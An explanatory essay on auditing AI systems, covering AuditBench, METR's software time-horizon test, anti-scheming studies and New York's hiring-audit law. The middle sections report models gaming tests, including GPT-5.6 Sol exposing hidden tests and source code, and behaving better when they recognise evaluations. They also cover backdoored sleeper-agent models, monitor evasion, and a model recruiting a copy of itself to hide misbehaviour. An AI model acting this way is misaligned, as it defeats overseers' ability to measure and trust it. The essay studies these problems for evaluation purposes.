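Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activity called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in x. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many features, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one word. People or language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in eight runs. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with assisted text completion, which doesn't use the model's internals, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe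 another model's activity in words.

A feature can also reveal the right subject without revealing the behaviour. For the model that wrote code to pass impossible tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed what the model was doing. A stronger investigator might have inferred the behaviour from these features, so the success rates depend on Haiku's skill as well as the quality of the tools. Haiku did not use the unassisted text completion tool at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

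An unplanned fault showed the value of training data. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for faults they hadn't planted and found that in 20.3% the target had continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. All but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models that had gone through the stronger second round of training, so the researchers examined that round's data. An average of 11.2% of the examples wrongly presented a user's message as the answer to imitate.

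The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The transcripts had been enough to establish the failure pattern and narrow it down to one round of training, but the researchers needed the training data to find the cause and had to retrain the models to confirm it. An outside auditor who could only query the models could not have found or confirmed the cause.

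### The dispute over access

Examples like this support the case made in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) for giving auditors the model's weights, as well as "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of trying many inputs. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. The paper's strongest argument is that, without extra assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee that there are none.

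Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that this kind of access has advantages. The same test works on any system with the same kinds of input and output, so a regulator can compare products from different companies and reuse the test when a developer changes a model's design. Auditors also need less technical skill than they would to study each design.

AuditBench supports this. To examine the models' internals, the researchers relied on a sparse autoencoder that another company had trained specifically for Llama 3.3 70B. They also had to choose layers, filters and steering strengths by trial and error on 12 of the models. An auditor could send the same text prompts to another language model without any of this work.

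The two papers disagree less than their titles and summaries suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They want to limit that access because it costs more and may expose trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses on the developer's own computers, or work in a secure room on its premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and legal rules. These precedents make secrecy a weak reason to refuse all further access, although nobody has yet built an interface that combines security with the flexibility auditors want.

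In the AuditBench table, the best query tools beat every tool that used internals. This supports Cen and Alur less than it first appears to, because the table compares tools rather than levels of access. An auditor who has the weights can also use every query tool, so having the weights can't reduce what a competent auditor can find.

The table also shows that chat alone, which resembles the access most developers give customers, had a success rate of only 35.5%. To use text completion or user sampling, an auditor has to send the model text outside the usual conversation format, which a chat product doesn't allow. An auditor who wants to use the most successful tool therefore has to ask the developer for more access than customers get, but doesn't need the weights.

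Two other studies that Sheshadri and colleagues summarise suggest that wider access to a model helps auditors. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare a target model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that gives a finished model new behaviour. The language model inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that only questioned the target. This comparison requires the version from before fine-tuning, which a developer has but may not share.

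Many current tools for reading a model's internals still add little, and Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles and similar tools have not clearly helped auditing agents. Regulators therefore have better evidence for requiring developers to provide training data, earlier versions of a model and text access outside the chat format than for relying on sparse autoencoders. Casper and colleagues are right that queries alone miss too much, but their paper doesn't show that today's internals tools can find what queries miss.

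### When no test case meets the condition

Queries can't guarantee that a failure is absent. Suppose two models give the same outputs except on inputs that meet some condition, where one of them fails. If none of the auditor's inputs meets the condition, the auditor gets identical results from both models. Any rule for judging those results must then pass both models or fail both, even if the auditor chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs.

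Random test cases can easily miss a rare condition. If one case in 100,000 meets it, a test of 3,000 cases has a 97% chance of including no such case. If the condition appears in use but never in the test population, a test of any size will miss it.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an auditor who used only prompts set in 2023 would have missed it. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models that deleted data or made damaging changes to code when Anthropic staff used them, but generally not when other people did. A model that recognises when it is being tested could similarly hide a fault from auditors.

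Tools that read a model's internals can miss a hidden behaviour, because the model's activity depends on its input. One of the AuditBench behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that used internals helped. Three of those tools read the model's activity on a fixed set of 50 general questions. If nothing in the questions suggested that an Anthropic researcher was asking, the activity probably showed little sign of the behaviour.

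Using assisted user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When these models wrote the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the models treated people from different AI companies. Training had left traces of the condition in the text the models produced, so the investigator didn't have to guess it. A query-only audit can therefore do better than the argument about two identical models implies, but only when such traces exist.

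Internal activity is more useful once the condition occurs. In follow-up work on the model that inserted weaknesses, a simple classifier detected whether the trigger was present from the model's internal activity, with an AUC above 0.99. A developer could run such a classifier while people use the model, since users may create situations the auditor never thought of. Researchers had planted this trigger and could produce it at will, so a natural fault may be harder to recognise.

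Casper and colleagues suggest that a model's internals could also provide evidence that it lacks a behavior. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. This would be stronger evidence than a list of neutral answers. But a capable model could hardly discuss politics sensibly without representing what the user had just said, so most models would probably fail this test whether they pander or not. Passing it would also be weak evidence if the classifier was poor or the auditor tried few kinds of conversation.

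Barez and colleagues claim more broadly that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires understanding the mechanism. They point out that two models with identical outputs can compute them in completely different ways, so output tests can't establish which mechanism a model uses.

They call for verification that, by their own account of current methods, nobody can yet provide. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, but one could be in the other 70%. They advise auditors to say which part they examined and not to claim that no such mechanism exists. An audit of internals therefore has a sampling problem too, which is harder to measure because there is no agreed way to count a model's computations.

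### Checking an explanation against behaviour

Honesty steering shows the risk of trusting evidence from a model's internals too readily. The researchers calculated the difference in the target's activity between one honest and one dishonest answer, then added a scaled version of that difference to the target's activity while it replied. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator pursued these false leads and did worse than with chat alone. An auditor who took the admissions as an explanation of the model's behaviour would have reported faults that didn't exist.

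The label on a sparse autoencoder's feature also needs checking. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a clear meaning to people without affecting what the model does. A sparse autoencoder can also reproduce the model's activity accurately while computing it differently. Even careful work on very small networks has needed correction. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how networks learn a family of mathematical operations. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

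The paired queries from earlier audits can test such explanations. Suppose internal features suggest that a model is kinder to Anthropic researchers. An auditor can write 100 flawed research plans and send each one twice, changing only the user's stated employer. If the model praises 90 plans when the user claims to work at Anthropic and 30 when the user names another company, the stated employer affects its answers, and the auditor can report by how much. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can repeat the test.

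If the model praises equal numbers, the explanation may be wrong, or the behaviour may depend on something more specific, such as the subject of the plan. The auditor can use the internal features to choose what to vary next, but shouldn't report favouritism until a change in the input produces it.

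## A language model measured on software tasks: three results from one test

The AuditBench researchers could mark every guess because they had planted the behaviours themselves. In a test of how well a language model writes software, a program can check whether the code works, but the testers must still decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a result of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs.

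### From pass rates to a time horizon

The results are in hours because METR measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The model usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. An overall error rate would depend on how many hard tasks the testers had included, whereas the horizon gives the task length at which the error rate reaches 50%.

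The test has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to do the work and averaged their times. The model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then finds the curve that best fits the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

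Real curves can be much flatter. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. On a curve that flat, a small change in the pass rate moves the horizon a long way, and extra passes can even lower it. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and raising the 50% horizon.

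A few tasks can also decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. The fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt. Repeating the tasks with consistent results added little, like the repeated audits of each stroke model.

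Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the method works best when the test includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so little in the test limited how high the estimate could go. Its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, though no task in the test was longer than 30 hours. METR warns on its web page that any result above 16 hours is unreliable.

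### Three ways to count the same runs

GPT-5.6 Sol made this worse by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests with code it had hidden in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

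A tester can count a run like this as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. To see how much the choice matters, take 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 30 honest passes, 30 failures and 40 passes by cheating. If β stays at 0.6, rearranging the formula for the curve gives the horizon for any pass rate p:

h = 16 × (p / (1 − p))^(1/0.6)

| Cheating runs | Pass rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
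|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 30 of 60 (50%) | 16 hours | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | 70 of 100 (70%) | 66 hours | More than 270 hours |

The example is simpler than METR's analysis, which fits all the tasks together and lets β change too, but it shows how one set of runs can produce horizons that differ by a factor of 17. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor was at least 24.

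The two higher estimates also lie beyond the longest task, so they depend on the shape of the curve where there are no data. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no results, and the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

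METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

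### Why a pass is not enough

Each way of counting the runs in which the model cheated makes a different assumption about how it would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, which tends to understate its ability because it could probably have solved some honestly. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks, because the discarded runs would then be the ones it was most likely to fail. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all.

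Whether to count cheating as success or failure also depends on what the result is for. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure, since code that finds the hidden tests is useless outside the test. Someone who wants to know how often the model will get past an automatic checker should count it as success. Neither rate shows what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. To measure that, the tester has to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, although the model may find new loopholes. When METR (2026) revised its test in January, it changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on.

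Whichever rate testers want, they have to know which runs involved cheating. The final output may not show this, because a model that copies the hidden answer can submit the same text as one that solves the problem. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review the ones it flags. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could also read the model's written reasoning. Any cheating that the reviewers miss counts as success, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

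This is an exception to the rule that inputs, outputs and correct answers are enough to measure an error rate. METR also needed a record of how the model reached its output, though not an explanation of why it cheats. A reviewer who sees the model open the file with the answer can mark the run as cheating without knowing whether the habit came from its training or from the wording of the task, which METR believes can also affect how often models cheat.

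Longer tasks solve only the problem of estimating beyond the data. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's staff to score. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human judges are harder to fool with stolen test answers than a program is, but they score slowly and may disagree about what counts as useful.

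### When a model recognises the test

A model can also distort a test by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of misconduct, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will get a low error rate.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 simulated settings. They then trained models to reason about written rules against this behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

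However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. To test whether this affected the result, the researchers changed how strongly the reasoning expressed that suspicion. The models took fewer covert actions when it expressed more suspicion and more when it expressed less. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from models recognising the tests. The experiment could change only the written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

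Anthropic tried to get around this when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the model's system card describes. Its researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguished test-like situations from realistic ones, suppressed them, and reran tests of misconduct. Most of these changes made the model behave moderately worse, though still better than many earlier models. Suppressing certain patterns made it behave much worse in some situations.

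That suggests the low rates depended partly on whatever the researchers suppressed, which may have been more than test recognition. A pattern that marks a situation as fake could also help the model detect suspicious requests, so suppressing it might make the model comply with a harmful request for reasons unrelated to tests. Changing a model's internals can also create new faults, as when honesty steering led the AuditBench models to admit to things they had not done. The rate after suppression is therefore not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

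### Why more test cases don't help

Test recognition breaks the assumption that the test cases come from the population that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the measured rate will be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be 10%. With 18,450 test cases, the tester would know the 1.9% rate to within one percentage point, and with a hundred times as many, to within a tenth of a point, but neither test would bring the estimate closer to 10%.

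If the tester could tell which cases the model had recognised as tests, they could get the correct rate of 10% from the other tenth, provided those cases resembled ordinary use. But reading the model's reasoning identifies only the cases where it mentions a test. If the model recognises every case, the tester has no unrecognised cases to compare. The same problem arises when a shortcut in X-rays matches the diagnosis perfectly.

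Recent models make this harder. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model also scored slightly lower on some tests of biological knowledge, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is possible, but the conflicting results could equally be because different groups use different tests. To find out, someone would have to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the questions the same.

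A rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of runs without the safeguards used in its released version, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The training may well have worked, but if GPT-6 Astra is more likely to recognise this kind of test, it could be behaving better only in such tests. Running the same test more times wouldn't show which explanation is right.

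### Tests built from real work

One way around the problem is to measure models on work that people need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. Tasks like these contain fewer signs that a model is being tested, and they are drawn from the work that matters to OpenAI.

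These rates are far below what METR's results would suggest, even if every cheating run counts as a failure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He argues that benchmarks have badly misled forecasters about real work. The gap doesn't show that models recognise METR's tests, because other differences could contribute to it. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear rules for success, while real work is often ambiguous. METR also times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may finish much faster.

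Success rates on real work are also estimates, because nobody has a program that can check every research task. They depend on which tasks researchers choose to give an agent, so if researchers get better at choosing, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) avoids this selection problem by using a fixed set of tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

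### Monitoring after release

Developers can also monitor a model while people are using it. When OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 Sol's use inside the company, it found incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents happened in real use, so nobody had to assume that a test resembled real use.

The number of incidents a monitor reports also depends on how many it misses. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of those cases, so the reported rate is 0.8%. If the next model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40%, the reported rate falls to 0.4% and the new model looks twice as safe. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models showed much less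 misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that checking this requires extensive access to the developer's internal systems.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, yet the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Its awareness may have helped it cheat, since a model that knows a program will score its work has a reason to look for the hidden tests. In that case, it would cheat less in ordinary use than in METR's test, and its pass rate in the test would be too high. Testers who find that a model recognises tests therefore can't just assume that the true rate is worse than the measured one.

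## Hiring tools in New York: an audit law that asks only for rates

METR could publish three results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting the runs in which it cheated. A law that requires an audit has to specify the counting rules in advance, or each company will choose its own. New York City's Local Law 144, which governs software that screens job applicants, specifies one calculation and leaves much of the rest open. Employers have to publish how often the software selects people of each sex and race, but they don't have to show that it selects the right people or explain why the rates differ. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) nevertheless calls the law the most developed of the audit mandates it reviews.

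### Which tools and which auditors

The city passed the law in 2021, and its detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. In comments on the city's web page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone objected to the notice period. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year.

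The law covers software that gives applicants a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the second condition to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives the software's score and an interview score equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet the definition.

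The rule bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But employers hire the auditors, and one public commenter warned the city that auditing is an industry that has to please its customers. The rule also doesn't settle whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as Cen and Alur point out, or how much access the auditor gets.

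### Working out an impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = (30/100) / (50/100) = 0.60

The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance says employers don't have to act on the results, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

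Selection rates don't measure how often a hiring tool makes mistakes. To count errors, the auditor would need to know which applicants would have done the job well, and employers, like lenders, never find that out about the people they reject. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each include 40 who would do the job well, and a tool picks 40 from each group at random. Its impact ratio is 1.00, but on average it rejects 24 suitable applicants and selects 24 unsuitable ones in each group, an error rate of 48%. If instead 50 applicants in one group and 30 in the other were suitable, a tool that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.60.

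The ratio is also uncertain when groups are small. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.60 runs from about 0.42 to 0.86, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. With 1,000 in each, it runs from 0.54 to 0.67. The city does not require auditors to report this interval. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, and it comes from 7 selections among 17 applicants. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because these 17 women are less than 2% of the sample, the auditor could have left out their ratio and published only the number of applicants, their selection rate and a reason for the omission.

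### Tools that give scores

When a tool scores applicants and leaves the employer to choose a threshold, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median.

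An employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants could easily run into this problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If men have 18 of the 20 highest scores, the ratio at the employer's threshold is 2%/18%, or 0.11. An auditor could calculate this second ratio from the same scores, but the city doesn't require it.

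### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had less than 80% of the rate of a group of White applicants. The remaining sets showed fewer clear trends.

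*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that 96% of 386 ratios in an earlier and smaller collection were above 0.8. This is compatible with the later finding, which counts audits rather than individual ratios. If an audit contains 18 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96¹⁸, or about 52%. A single low ratio in a long table may therefore be due to chance and needs to be confirmed on new applicants.

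Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several they far outnumbered those who had. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only their number. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 known members of one group and 50% of the most selected group, and another 100 applicants have not given their group. The published ratio is 0.80. If all 100 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be (40/200)/0.50, or 0.40. If the tool selected them all, the first group's selection rate would be 1.40 times the other group's.

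Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the missing applicants the tool selected. If it selected 45 of the 100 in the example, the ratio could range only from 0.52 to 1.17.

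Employers with too little data of their own may use test data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough applicants, random scores give ratios close to 1 for any tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

An employer may also rely on data that a vendor has pooled from several customers, if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer selects 60% of applicants of either sex and another selects 20%. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women to the second, 52 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women are selected overall. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although each employer's ratio is 1.00. Pooling misled the testers of the pneumonia network in the same way. It can also hide a low ratio at one employer when the ratios at others are higher.

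### Few audits and little enforcement

Most employers that researchers checked had not published an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that only 18 of the 391 employers in the *Null Compliance* study had posted one. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided its tool isn't covered.

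The city had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

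That post also says the city received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains that applicants often don't know an employer has used such a tool. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know was used, so the number of complaints doesn't show how many violations there were.

The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action. In August 2026, the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt were still citing the Comptroller's findings as the notable development under the law. Their article is weak evidence about what the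 city has done since, but the promised change was slow to attract attention.

Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. An employer may reasonably fear a published ratio of 0.60 more than the fine, because a rejected applicant could use the ratio in a lawsuit. In December 2025, New York State made such lawsuits easier to bring by writing into its Human Rights Law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the employer intended. The federal government, by contrast, ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. Federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out.

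### Using a published ratio

If an applicant's group has a ratio of 0.60, the tool selected people in that group at 60% of the highest group's rate in the data the auditor used. She can't work out her own chances from the ratio, because the data may come from other employers and other jobs. The ratio also doesn't show that the tool judged her wrongly.

An employer can use the ratio as a warning and repeat the calculation on its own applicants for each job, at the threshold it actually uses. A ratio near 1 would not show that the tool is fair, because the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejects everyone with a career gap might have a ratio near 1 and still reject many people who have been ill.

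A regulator can use low ratios to decide where to investigate first, but not to rank products. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor follows the city's definition and compares every group with the most selected one. Auditors differed on which groups to include in the comparison. Many audits also lack details needed for comparison over time, such as the tool's version.

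None of these people can learn the cause from the ratio. Columbia News Service describes a case, from a book by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, of a tool that downgraded résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Other tools may rely on graduation year or postcode, which can stand in for age or race. A low ratio for women could come from a rule that penalises the word "women's", or from an advertisement that attracted few women with a required licence. Submitting the same résumés with and without that word could distinguish between these causes.

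Local Law 144 sets only a minimum, so auditors may add such tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have published audits under the law, adds reviews of governance and risk to the required ratios. But employers pay for the audits and have little reason to buy more than the law requires, especially when the results might help someone sue them.

### What other rules require

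The European Union's AI Act, which counts hiring software as high-risk, requires more than selection rates. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Annex IV requires technical documentation that gives a system's expected overall accuracy, its accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable sources of risk.

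A hiring tool's developer will therefore have to choose how to measure the correct answer. New York's rule does not require this. The developer could use managers' ratings of the people an employer hired, but those leave out everyone the employer rejected and may contain the managers' own biases. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026, and they will now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, according to the timetable the National Law Review reported that month.

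The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which is voluntary, comes closest to requiring developers to explain why a system failed. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to include a root-cause analysis when they report a serious incident. They have to describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could do this without knowing how the model computed those outputs. The duty also begins only after a serious incident, so it doesn't cover small errors that accumulate slowly.

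In the United States, new state laws rely more on notice and human review. From January 2026, the amended Illinois Human Rights Act requires employers to give notice when they use AI and bans discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt. The National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* describes a California law that, from July 2027, will require a human to take part in automated dismissals and disciplinary decisions and will give the employee a person to contact. These duties may help the worker concerned, but they don't produce counts that an auditor could use to calculate rates.

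| Rule | Rate | Failure pattern | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates, no error rates | Differences in selection by sex and race | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for specific groups | Foreseeable sources of risk, but no tested cause for each failure |
| EU code of practice, incident reports | Not required | Related patterns from monitoring | Root-cause analysis |
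| New York State Human Rights Law | No routine report | A discriminatory effect can support a claim | Not required for a claim |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendments | Not required | No report, but a ban on discriminatory use | Not required |
| Proposed robustness audits | Result against a stated criterion | Comparison across relevant groups | Required where relevant, with test evidence |

Under the New York State law, a rejected applicant can begin a discrimination claim by showing a difference in selection rates, without knowing what produced it. The employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is related to the job, that the business needs it, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. That defence needs evidence about what the tool measures, which an impact ratio can't provide.

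### Looking for the source of a failure

Owotogbe and colleagues propose that auditors routinely look for causes. Their October 2026 paper is about robustness, which is whether a system still works acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies, had 128 practitioners rate them, and added one that the practitioners suggested.

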